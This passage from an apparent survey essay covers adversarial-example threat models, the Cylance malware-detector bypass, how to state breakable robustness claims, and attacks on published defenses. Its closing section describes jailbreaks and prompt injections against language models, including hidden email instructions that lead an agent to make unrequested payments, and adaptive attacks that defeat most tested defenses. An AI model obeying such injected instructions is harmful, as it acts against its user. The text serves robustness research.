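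On this account, imperceptibility has little to do with it. Goodfellow wants ε to be as large as possible without changing any labels, so that the test covers more images. This is also why he prefers the L∞ norm. Among MNIST digits other than 1s, the closest two of different classes are only 2.83 apart in L2, while random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved an image by 4.8 and left the digit readable. An L2 ball large enough to include the noise could therefore include a different digit. In L∞, the noise is 0.3 and the closest different digit is 0.76 away. (Tramèr and colleagues later found changes within 0.3 that altered the label people gave, so the L∞ ball isn't entirely safe for this purpose either.)

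Researchers who give this reason for studying norm balls accept most of what the critics say about them. Goodfellow writes that norm balls are "not a current, applied security problem". Kannan and colleagues say in their paper on a defense that realistic attackers would probably use methods that norm balls don't describe well.

Researchers still justify the lp ball mainly by its convenience. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) calls the lp threat model a "natural starting point" before criticising it for treating every direction of change, and every image, alike. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security, says lp attacks are attractive because they affect many kinds of system, are easy to construct, and have a size that roughly matches what we think people would notice. The first two properties would also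 matter to an attacker, but neither is a reason to expect attackers to stay inside the ball.

Researchers proposed the norm-ball test as a first problem, hoping that solving it would help with the next one. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues thought that it hadn't, because the best defenses trained on the same measure later used to score them, and Sharma and Chen's attacks suggested that the benefit didn't carry over. A year later, Kang and colleagues got more encouraging results. Training at a moderate L∞ bound gave some protection against the other kinds of attack they tried.

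The reply therefore has some support, but a higher score inside the ball isn't part of it. Gilmer and colleagues suggest withholding several kinds of content-preserving change from training, then testing the finished defense on them. A defender who calls the ball a first step could report those results next to the usual score, and it seems reasonable to ask for them after more than a decade of work on that step.

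### Attackers who care about appearance

Some attackers do want their changes to be hard to see. *AdVersarial* (2018) examines ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. Publishers can disguise an advertisement in a page's code, and a blocker that looks at the finished page is harder to evade in that way, but it depends on an image classifier. Slight changes to advertisements, advertising labels and ordinary page content misled seven visual ad detectors with a 100% success rate, in the setting of real web pages.

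Evading an image-based ad blocker is about as close to the norm-bounded threat model as a real attack is likely to come. Publishers have a motive because they lose money when people block their advertisements. They start from a particular image that an advertiser has paid for, and the advertiser won't want it visibly distorted. They control every pixel, and they can install the blocker and study it for as long as they like.

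Even so, the publisher doesn't need the change to be indistinguishable. Readers never see the original advertisement, so they wouldn't notice a slightly different background or a patterned border. The case fits the content-preserving row of the table better than the indistinguishable row, and Gilmer and colleagues could accept it without changing their argument much.

Robustness inside the ball can be valuable. If an ad blocker withstood every small change, publishers would have to make larger, visible ones, which would make the advertisement less attractive to the advertiser. The defense would put the attacker at a disadvantage even if it never stopped the attack altogether. The boxing pirate, by contrast, loses almost nothing by making a larger change, because viewers don't mind a cropped picture.

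*AdVersarial* also describes an attack in which a malicious user posts a subtly altered picture on Facebook, causing the ad blocker to hide somebody else's post. Appearance matters here because a strange-looking picture might arouse suspicion, but again the attacker can start from any picture.

### What real attackers seem to do

The argument so far has been about hypothetical attackers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for real ones. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent websites. In July 2022, there were roughly 9,000 pages that the detector could not classify with confidence and passed to human experts.

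Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a few of the others and found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades. They saw no sign that anyone had used gradients.

The sample has a serious gap because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A successful attacker would produce pages that the detector accepts with high confidence, and those would never have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove a negative here and that real attackers may compute gradients. Their evidence is better at showing that low-effort methods still work, which supports the claim that attackers often have an easier option than computing gradients.

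They also describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The upper layers stop attacks that depend on volume, such as sending thousands of slightly different messages to see which get through. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. The system doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not learn which layer stopped a message, or whether machine learning was involved. A robust accuracy score for the network in the last layer would measure only a small part of this system.

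Apruzzese and colleagues drew some evidence about attackers' effort from a 2021 contest in which teams had to alter phishing pages to get past a hidden detector, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both relied on what they already knew about phishing. An attacker who is paying staff might well accept more queries to have a working attack sooner, but papers usually count only queries. Apruzzese and colleagues also examined 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

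Some researchers conclude that a defense can be valuable even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because most real attackers fit that description. Evaluators who insist on white-box tests would disagree. White-box tests are still the safer choice when a defender claims to know how robust a model is, but a company deciding what to install may reasonably care more about the attackers it already faces.

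The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is about how attackers search for adversarial examples, not about the lp-ball that limits which examples count. An attacker can look for a small change by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who tries random alterations to a file and keeps whichever works best. This attacker would probably need more attempts than one with gradients, but a defender couldn't dismiss the result just because the attack didn't use them.

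The 2026 paper on network intrusion repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients. It cites earlier work for this, so it adds little evidence of its own.

### Who has access to real systems

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI about what outsiders could see and do in their systems. A white-box attack requires access to the model and the ability to send it inputs. Only 4.1% of respondents said that outsiders had both. Without the requirement for model access, the figure rose to 34.6%.

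They also asked how many queries an outsider could make, and compared the answers with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed:

| Queries | Share of systems that allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |

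(The other 19.1% of respondents didn't answer.)

Grosse and colleagues see a mismatch because hardly any system sets its query limit at the number most attacks need. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more. The last three rows together show that about 24% of the systems would permit it. They make the same adjustment for other attacks and conclude that all six types they studied are possible in practice, even though the assumptions in research papers are often too generous to the attacker.

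These figures describe access, not successful attacks. Respondents, recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts, reported on their own systems. The survey probably also understates what attackers can do. An employee may have access that the public lacks, and an outsider can train a similar model and use it to find inputs that may also fool the real one. This second approach would suit the systems of a further 7.4% of respondents, who said that outsiders could submit inputs but not see outputs.

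Gilmer and colleagues objected mainly to the limits on what an attacker may change, while Grosse and colleagues' survey tests a complaint about what an attacker may know. Even if a system's model is public, the system could face attackers who never make a small perturbation.

Some evidence suggests that attacks on models happen without reaching the news. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), an earlier survey of practitioners, found cases of evasion (inputs designed to fool a model) and of tampering with training data, though they were less common than other security incidents. Finding no attacks in a public database is therefore weak evidence that nobody attacks models. But "evasion" covers any change to an input, so these cases don't show that attackers make small changes.

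*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews well-known "real-world" attacks, mostly from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. It considers whether a real attacker would have gained anything from each one, and whether the people responsible were academics with no malicious purpose. It recommends design changes that make attacks less likely, whatever model the system uses.

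All of this evidence is about attackers who still have easy options. If phishing detectors learned to recognise the old tricks, phishers would switch to the next easiest method, which might be a small perturbation found by trial and error. A company can reasonably fix other things first while such attacks are rare, but their current rarity is weak evidence that they will stay rare.

### The Cylance bypass

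Companies that sell products also dispute breaks, usually without having published a threat model. On 18 July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber announced a way to get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network. The method added material to a malicious file without changing what the file did. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers called it a universal bypass and reported that it worked on over 83% of 384 malicious files. They had not given the product's maker time to prepare a fix.

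BlackBerry Cylance (2019) first confirmed that the issue could be used "to bypass the anti-malware component of the product". Within three days, by 21 July, it had narrowed that statement, saying that this was "not a universal bypass as reported" and that the technique affected only one of several anti-malware components, "in certain circumstances".

The company was right about the word "universal", since the method fails on one file in six. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a note from an independent body that handles security flaws, reports a 50% success rate in Cylance's own tests. But according to the note, an attacker would need little effort at either rate. If five malicious programs each have an independent 50% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries all five has a 97% chance of getting at least one through.

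The reply about components shifts the claim from the model to the whole product. BlackBerry Cylance pointed out that CylancePROTECT also monitored memory, scripts and connected devices. This kind of reply is fair, and Apruzzese and colleagues would agree that attackers have to get past a system and not only a model. To show that the other layers helped in this case, the company could have run the altered files against the complete product and published how many those layers stopped. Its statements give no such figure. They also mention two other Cylance products that offer further protection, but only customers who had bought those products would have benefited.

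An lp norm would not have helped settle the dispute, because the attacker could add as much to a file as they liked and it would still clearly be malware. This was a content-constrained attack in the terms of Gilmer and colleagues. The only published standard was the one implied by selling an antivirus product, that it should catch malicious files whatever else they contain.

The two sides also disagreed about the fix. Cylance checked files for tampering, adjusted the model so a few features couldn't dominate its decision, and removed the most easily manipulated features. It told CERT that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability. A Skylight researcher quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* thought a proper solution would mean choosing new features, retraining the model and testing it thoroughly. CERT expected the patch to stop the published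 attack, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough room to try again.

BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (September 2019) reports a test that the company requested from SE Labs, an independent testing organisation. SE Labs altered common malware using Skylight's method and some others, and the updated product caught every version. This is better evidence than the company's assurance in July, but the announcement doesn't give the number of files tested. It also doesn't mention any attempt to study the repaired model and design a new attack against it, which is how Skylight found the original weakness.

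## How a claim can be stated so that a break settles it

Skylight and BlackBerry Cylance could argue over what counted as a bypass because the company had never published a list of the attacks its product should withstand. A researcher who proposes a defense can prevent most arguments of this kind by stating the limits before anyone attacks. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues explain what to state and publish, and most of their advice takes away a reply that a defender might otherwise make later:

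| What the defender states or publishes | Reply it prevents |
|---|---|
| Which errors count, and whether attacks are targeted | "That mistake doesn't matter to us" |
| The norm and ε, with a reason for choosing them | "The change was too large" or "It was the wrong kind of change" |
| What the attacker knows, and what stays secret | "The attacker knew too much" |
| The code and trained weights behind the reported figures | "That wasn't our model" |
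| The kinds of data the defense is for | "We only meant it for images" |

They accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. AI-Guardian's secret pattern failed the second condition. A fixed random vector that a defender adds to a network's output would also fail it, because anyone who knows what the output should have been can find the vector by subtraction.

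The guide assumes that small changes don't alter the true label, and it doesn't suggest how to settle disagreements about whether they do.

A threat model must also not restrict how an attacker searches for adversarial examples, according to Carlini and colleagues, who write that hardly any reasonable one would allow 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* adds that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defense more robust.

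*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, gives a short example of a claim that a break might not settle. The claim grants the attacker white-box access and an L2 change below 1.5, but it also specifies that the adversarial examples come from "gradient and approximation-based attacks". If an attacker found, by guessing, an image within 1.5 that the model misclassified, the defender could reject it as outside the claim.

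### A sample claim

A claim that fixes all five conditions for an in-scope break might read:

> On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the network in release 1.0 of our code keeps a robust accuracy of at least 60%. Colour values run from 0 to 1, and an attacker may change each one by up to 8/255 within that range. We count an image as lost if any such change makes the network give a label other than the one in the test set. The attacker may know everything about the network and use any method and any amount of computation. The network always gives the same answer to the same image, and we have published the weights that produced our results.

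The bound specifies the size and kind of change. The sentences about knowledge and weights cover access and the system under attack.

The rule about labels is the hardest on the defender, who can no longer object that a change turned a cat into a dog. A defender claiming 60% can accept this, because the claim allows 4,000 errors on the 10,000 test images, and Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of those images invalid after an attack at this bound. A defender who wanted to claim 95% would need people to judge the altered images instead, and would have to say in advance how many people and what counts as agreement.

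The 60% is a minimum, set below what the defender measured. If accuracy was 63% under the defender's own attacks, claiming at least 60% allows for a slightly better attack and makes clear how many extra failures would refute the claim. Researchers usually report the measured figure itself, which leaves readers to argue about whether a drop of half a point is a break.

Now suppose three people attack this network. (The results are invented.)

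One attack allows changes of up to 16/255 and cuts the accuracy to 8%. This doesn't refute the claim, because the defender didn't claim robustness to changes that large. The attack does show that robustness fades quickly outside the bound, which might matter to a buyer.

Another attacker tilts each picture by up to ten degrees, and accuracy drops to 25%. Subtracting the originals shows that nearly all the tilted pictures contain changes far above the claim's limit of 8/255, so this attack doesn't refute the claim either. If the defender had also written that the network was robust in general, the tilted pictures would be evidence against that statement. Carlini and colleagues recommend using rotations and other easy changes to test defenses with such general claims.

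The last attacker stays within 8/255 and publishes 4,300 altered images that the network gets wrong, including some it misclassified before they were altered. Accuracy is therefore at most 57%, and the claim is false. Anyone can confirm this by subtracting the originals and running the network, without reading the attack code or trusting the attacker. The same subtraction would have exposed the bug in the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere. Publishing only 3,800 such images would not refute the claim, but it would show that accuracy is at most 62%.

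### Adversarial logit pairing

Attackers have to respect the declared limits even when an easier attack is available. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) stayed within those limits in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, which tested ALP, the defense used in the previous section's calculation. Kannan and colleagues had claimed that ALP achieved 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against targeted white-box attacks with an L∞ bound of 16/255.

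Engstrom and colleagues started from the evaluation code released with ALP. Raising the number of attack steps from the default of 20 to 100 already lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own version of projected gradient descent and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. Under this attack, the network gave the correct label on 0.6% of images and the attacker's chosen label on 98.6%.

They also ran an untargeted attack, which is easier, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. They reported this result separately and did not count it against ALP's claim, which covered only robustness to targeted attacks. Excluding it did not change the outcome here, but if the targeted attack had left accuracy at 28%, the claim would have survived however far an untargeted attack lowered accuracy.

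In private correspondence, the ALP team acknowledged the result but said that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. They were still investigating those models when Engstrom and colleagues wrote. If that is true, the 0.6% applies only to the released models, and outsiders had no way to test the 27.9%. The guide by Carlini and colleagues, which appeared seven months later, asks researchers to release the model they evaluated. Two of the three ALP team members, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow, also co-wrote the guide.

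The break also removes the case for accepting ALP's loss of ordinary accuracy, at least for the released network. Goodfellow assumed that ALP gained 27.2 points under attack when calculating the break-even figure. Engstrom and colleagues found that at 16/255 the ALP network and an undefended one both had roughly 0% accuracy, so the gain was close to zero and no rate of attacks would justify the loss.

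The attack did need more steps against ALP than against an ordinary network, apparently because the loss, which guides the attack's search, varied more unevenly around each image. If Kannan and colleagues had limited the attacker to 20 steps, their claim might have survived, but the defense would not have protected anyone from an attacker who ran the search long enough.

### How the authors of 13 broken defenses responded

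*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports attacks on 13 defenses from three leading machine learning conferences. All 13 claimed white-box robustness, and the attackers tested each under the threat model its authors had declared. Nearly all of the defense papers had already tried attacks adapted to their own design, which almost no defense paper did in 2017. The attackers still lowered the accuracy of every one. Some of the results were:

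| Defense | L∞ bound | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error Correcting Codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup Inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, generative version | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

The last two figures are unimpressive compared with those of simpler models. The network underneath Mixup Inference scores 42.5% without the defense, so the defense added almost nothing. The 37% is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

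Before submitting their paper, the attackers wrote to each defense's developers and offered them the attack code or the altered images. One group never answered, but all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked, and several had helped. ME-Net's developers shared their trained models. Mixup Inference's developers said which of their two versions to attack, which made it hard to argue later that the attackers had picked the wrong one. Every group had either published its code or supplied it on request.

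This record is much calmer than the disputes over SABRE or InstaHide. A likely reason is that the attacks used the defenders' own models and stayed within the defenders' own bounds, which left few possible replies. However, we know of the acknowledgements only from the attackers, and a defender can accept that an attack works without accepting that the idea behind the defense is worthless. The attackers don't claim that the ideas are worthless either. When they removed ME-Net's processing step and attacked the network behind it, they could not reduce accuracy below 10%, even though nobody had trained that network on attacked images.

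The sample claim specifies that the network always gives the same answer for the same image because a model that uses randomness can misclassify even an unaltered image by chance. One of the 13 defenses, built on generative models, draws random numbers for each prediction. On MNIST, it misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time when the attackers submitted the same image repeatedly. At 5%, someone who submits an image 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The defender of a random model therefore has to say whether one wrong answer counts as a break, or what share of the answers must be wrong.

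### What challenges and leaderboards fix in advance

A public challenge sets the terms for everyone who enters. Mądry's group let contestants change each pixel by at most 0.3, the bird-or-bicycle contest specified how judges would decide what a picture shows, and the InstaHide challenge supplied the images to recover. But challenges are short-lived. Croce and colleagues point out that two contests at a major conference in 2017 and 2018 had fixed deadlines, so they recorded only the best defenses of the time. RobustML, an open-ended website, collected claims and relied on outsiders to test them, but outsiders did so too rarely.

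RobustBench fixes the L∞ bound at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 on ImageNet, fixes the L2 bound at 0.5 on the two CIFAR datasets, and assumes the attacker knows everything about the model. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves, and if anyone finds a stronger attack, they list the lower accuracy too. Entrants need a public paper and normally have to hand over the trained model, though not necessarily to the public. Under these rules, RobustBench could not have listed ALP's 27.9% as verified without access to the models behind it.

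AutoAttack is the same for every entry, whereas the main conclusion of *On Adaptive Attacks* is that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and need tuning to each defense. RobustBench deals with this by admitting only models on which standard attacks tend to work. It excludes three kinds of classifier:

- those whose gradients are zero, for instance because they round the input;
- those that use randomness when they classify, which makes the gradients noisy and changes what robust accuracy means;
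- those that solve an optimization problem for each prediction, which makes gradients very expensive or hard to compute.

Under these rules, at least five of the 13 defenses above could not have entered the leaderboard, because they draw random numbers when they classify. The rules exclude many defenses whose scores would have been too high, but they also exclude randomized smoothing, which needs random noise for its certificates and has a much better record. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can help and that the rules may bias the leaderboard. They chose reliable scores over admitting more defenses, and say they will relax the rules if someone finds a standard way to test the excluded designs.

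Because the leaderboard excludes some designs, we can't use it to judge which approach is best overall. When Croce and colleagues wrote, its top entries all used some form of adversarial training. Most excluded designs would probably have done worse, given how often they have failed, but even a good one would have no score. Its designers would have to publish their own threat model and hope that a competent attacker spends time trying to break the defense.

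Even for permitted models, the standard test can overstate robustness. One network's developers had reported 52.4% accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Running one of AutoAttack's four components from 30 starting points instead of one reduced accuracy further, to 7.4%. That component uses no gradients, so its success suggested that the gradient-based components were failing. AutoAttack now prints a warning when it detects this pattern.

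*VanillaBench* (2026) adds that RobustBench lists no undefended networks for comparison, so its users can't see how much ordinary accuracy a defense gives up. It finds that the newest robust models come closer to undefended ones than early models did, but that a substantial gap remains, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

### Language models

Much of the research on attacks has moved from image classifiers to language models, where it focuses mostly on jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer wants it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in something the model reads for its user, such as an email, and meant to make the model act against the user's wishes.

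Javier Rando, Jie Zhang and two colleagues argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026, first released in 2025 under a milder title) that claims about attacks on language models are harder to define and test than claims about attacks on image classifiers. An image's correct label depends on its content, so an attack makes sense only if it leaves that content unchanged. Researchers approximate this requirement by keeping the altered image within an lp-ball around the original. A jailbreak's harmful output would be wrong whatever the prompt was, so the attacker has no original prompt to stay close to, and researchers have no agreed equivalent of the lp-ball.

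Other conditions for an in-scope break are also hard to fix:

- "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge. Some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal, even a harmless one. A defense that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly and still miss whatever the judge misses.
- Some threat models let the attacker retrain the model as well as write prompts.
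- Companies update their models without notice, so a critic and a defender may be testing different systems.

Prompt injections are easier to judge in one respect, because anyone can check whether the model sent an email that nobody asked for. But there is still no limit on the text an attacker might write to cause this.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tuned to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two of the defenses, attacks from a fixed collection succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that adapted to the defenses succeeded over 95% of the time. In an online contest to defeat defenses by hand, more than 500 participants found hundreds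 of successful attacks on the same two defenses.

Nasr and colleagues followed each paper's own evaluation procedure where they could and checked the successful attacks by hand. This makes it harder for a defender to accuse them of changing the criteria for success, but it also means that attack success rates are not comparable across defenses.

A defender could still object that the attackers assumed they had plenty of computation. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defenses work, not how much computation an attack takes, and that a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of GPUs shouldn't count as secure because of the computation required. Based on the image disputes, I think the objection is worth hearing only if the defense's paper had stated a limit on the attacker's computation. Someone who claims to block a fixed list of known prompts may well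 be right, but that claim has little to do with attackers who can write new ones.

A claim about a language model could be as definite as the one for CIFAR-10. It might read, "In each of 500 listed tasks, version 2.1 of our agent reads one email of up to 200 words, which an attacker has written after at most 10,000 trial queries. In at most five of these tasks, the agent's log will show a payment the user did not request." The word limit restricts the attacker's input, as ε does for images, and the log is used in place of the label to judge whether an attack succeeded.

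Rando and colleagues mention similar limits, such as allowing jailbreaks only a fixed-length prefix, and say that the field has mostly avoided them. They report that some see this as a good sign, because researchers have moved from toy problems to the real one. They are not persuaded, because a field that can't make progress on narrow, well-defined problems has little hope with vague ones. Their argument is a good reason to study both kinds of problem. Success on the narrow claim would be measurable progress, but a company should not mistake it for protection, because an attacker who fails with 200 words will try 300.

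### Precise claims that don't matter

An attack can settle an exactly stated claim without showing whether the claim was worth making. One of the 13 defenses claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker may change up to 55 pixels. The new attack succeeded with a median change of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network, so the claim was false. But earlier work had shown that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit. If the attack had failed, the defense would have kept its score partly by giving labels that people no longer agreed with.

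Some claims about defenses have survived because their limits are narrow, but those limits also make them less useful. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that robustness from adversarial training still holds up in tests but does not carry over from one threat model to another, and that randomized smoothing typically certifies radii smaller than changes people can't see.

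Whether a limit is too narrow depends on the purpose of the claim. Carlini and colleagues list three purposes: stopping real attackers, finding rare failures, and measuring how far models fall short of people. A failure that occurs once in a billion cases has less than a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million random trials, so a deliberate search for bad inputs is useful even if nobody would attack the system. Rando and colleagues similarly want each paper to say whether it is about real security or scientific understanding. A defender who makes the sample claim for scientific purposes can choose 8/255 because other researchers use it, but one who makes it about security needs to name an attacker who would stay within that bound.
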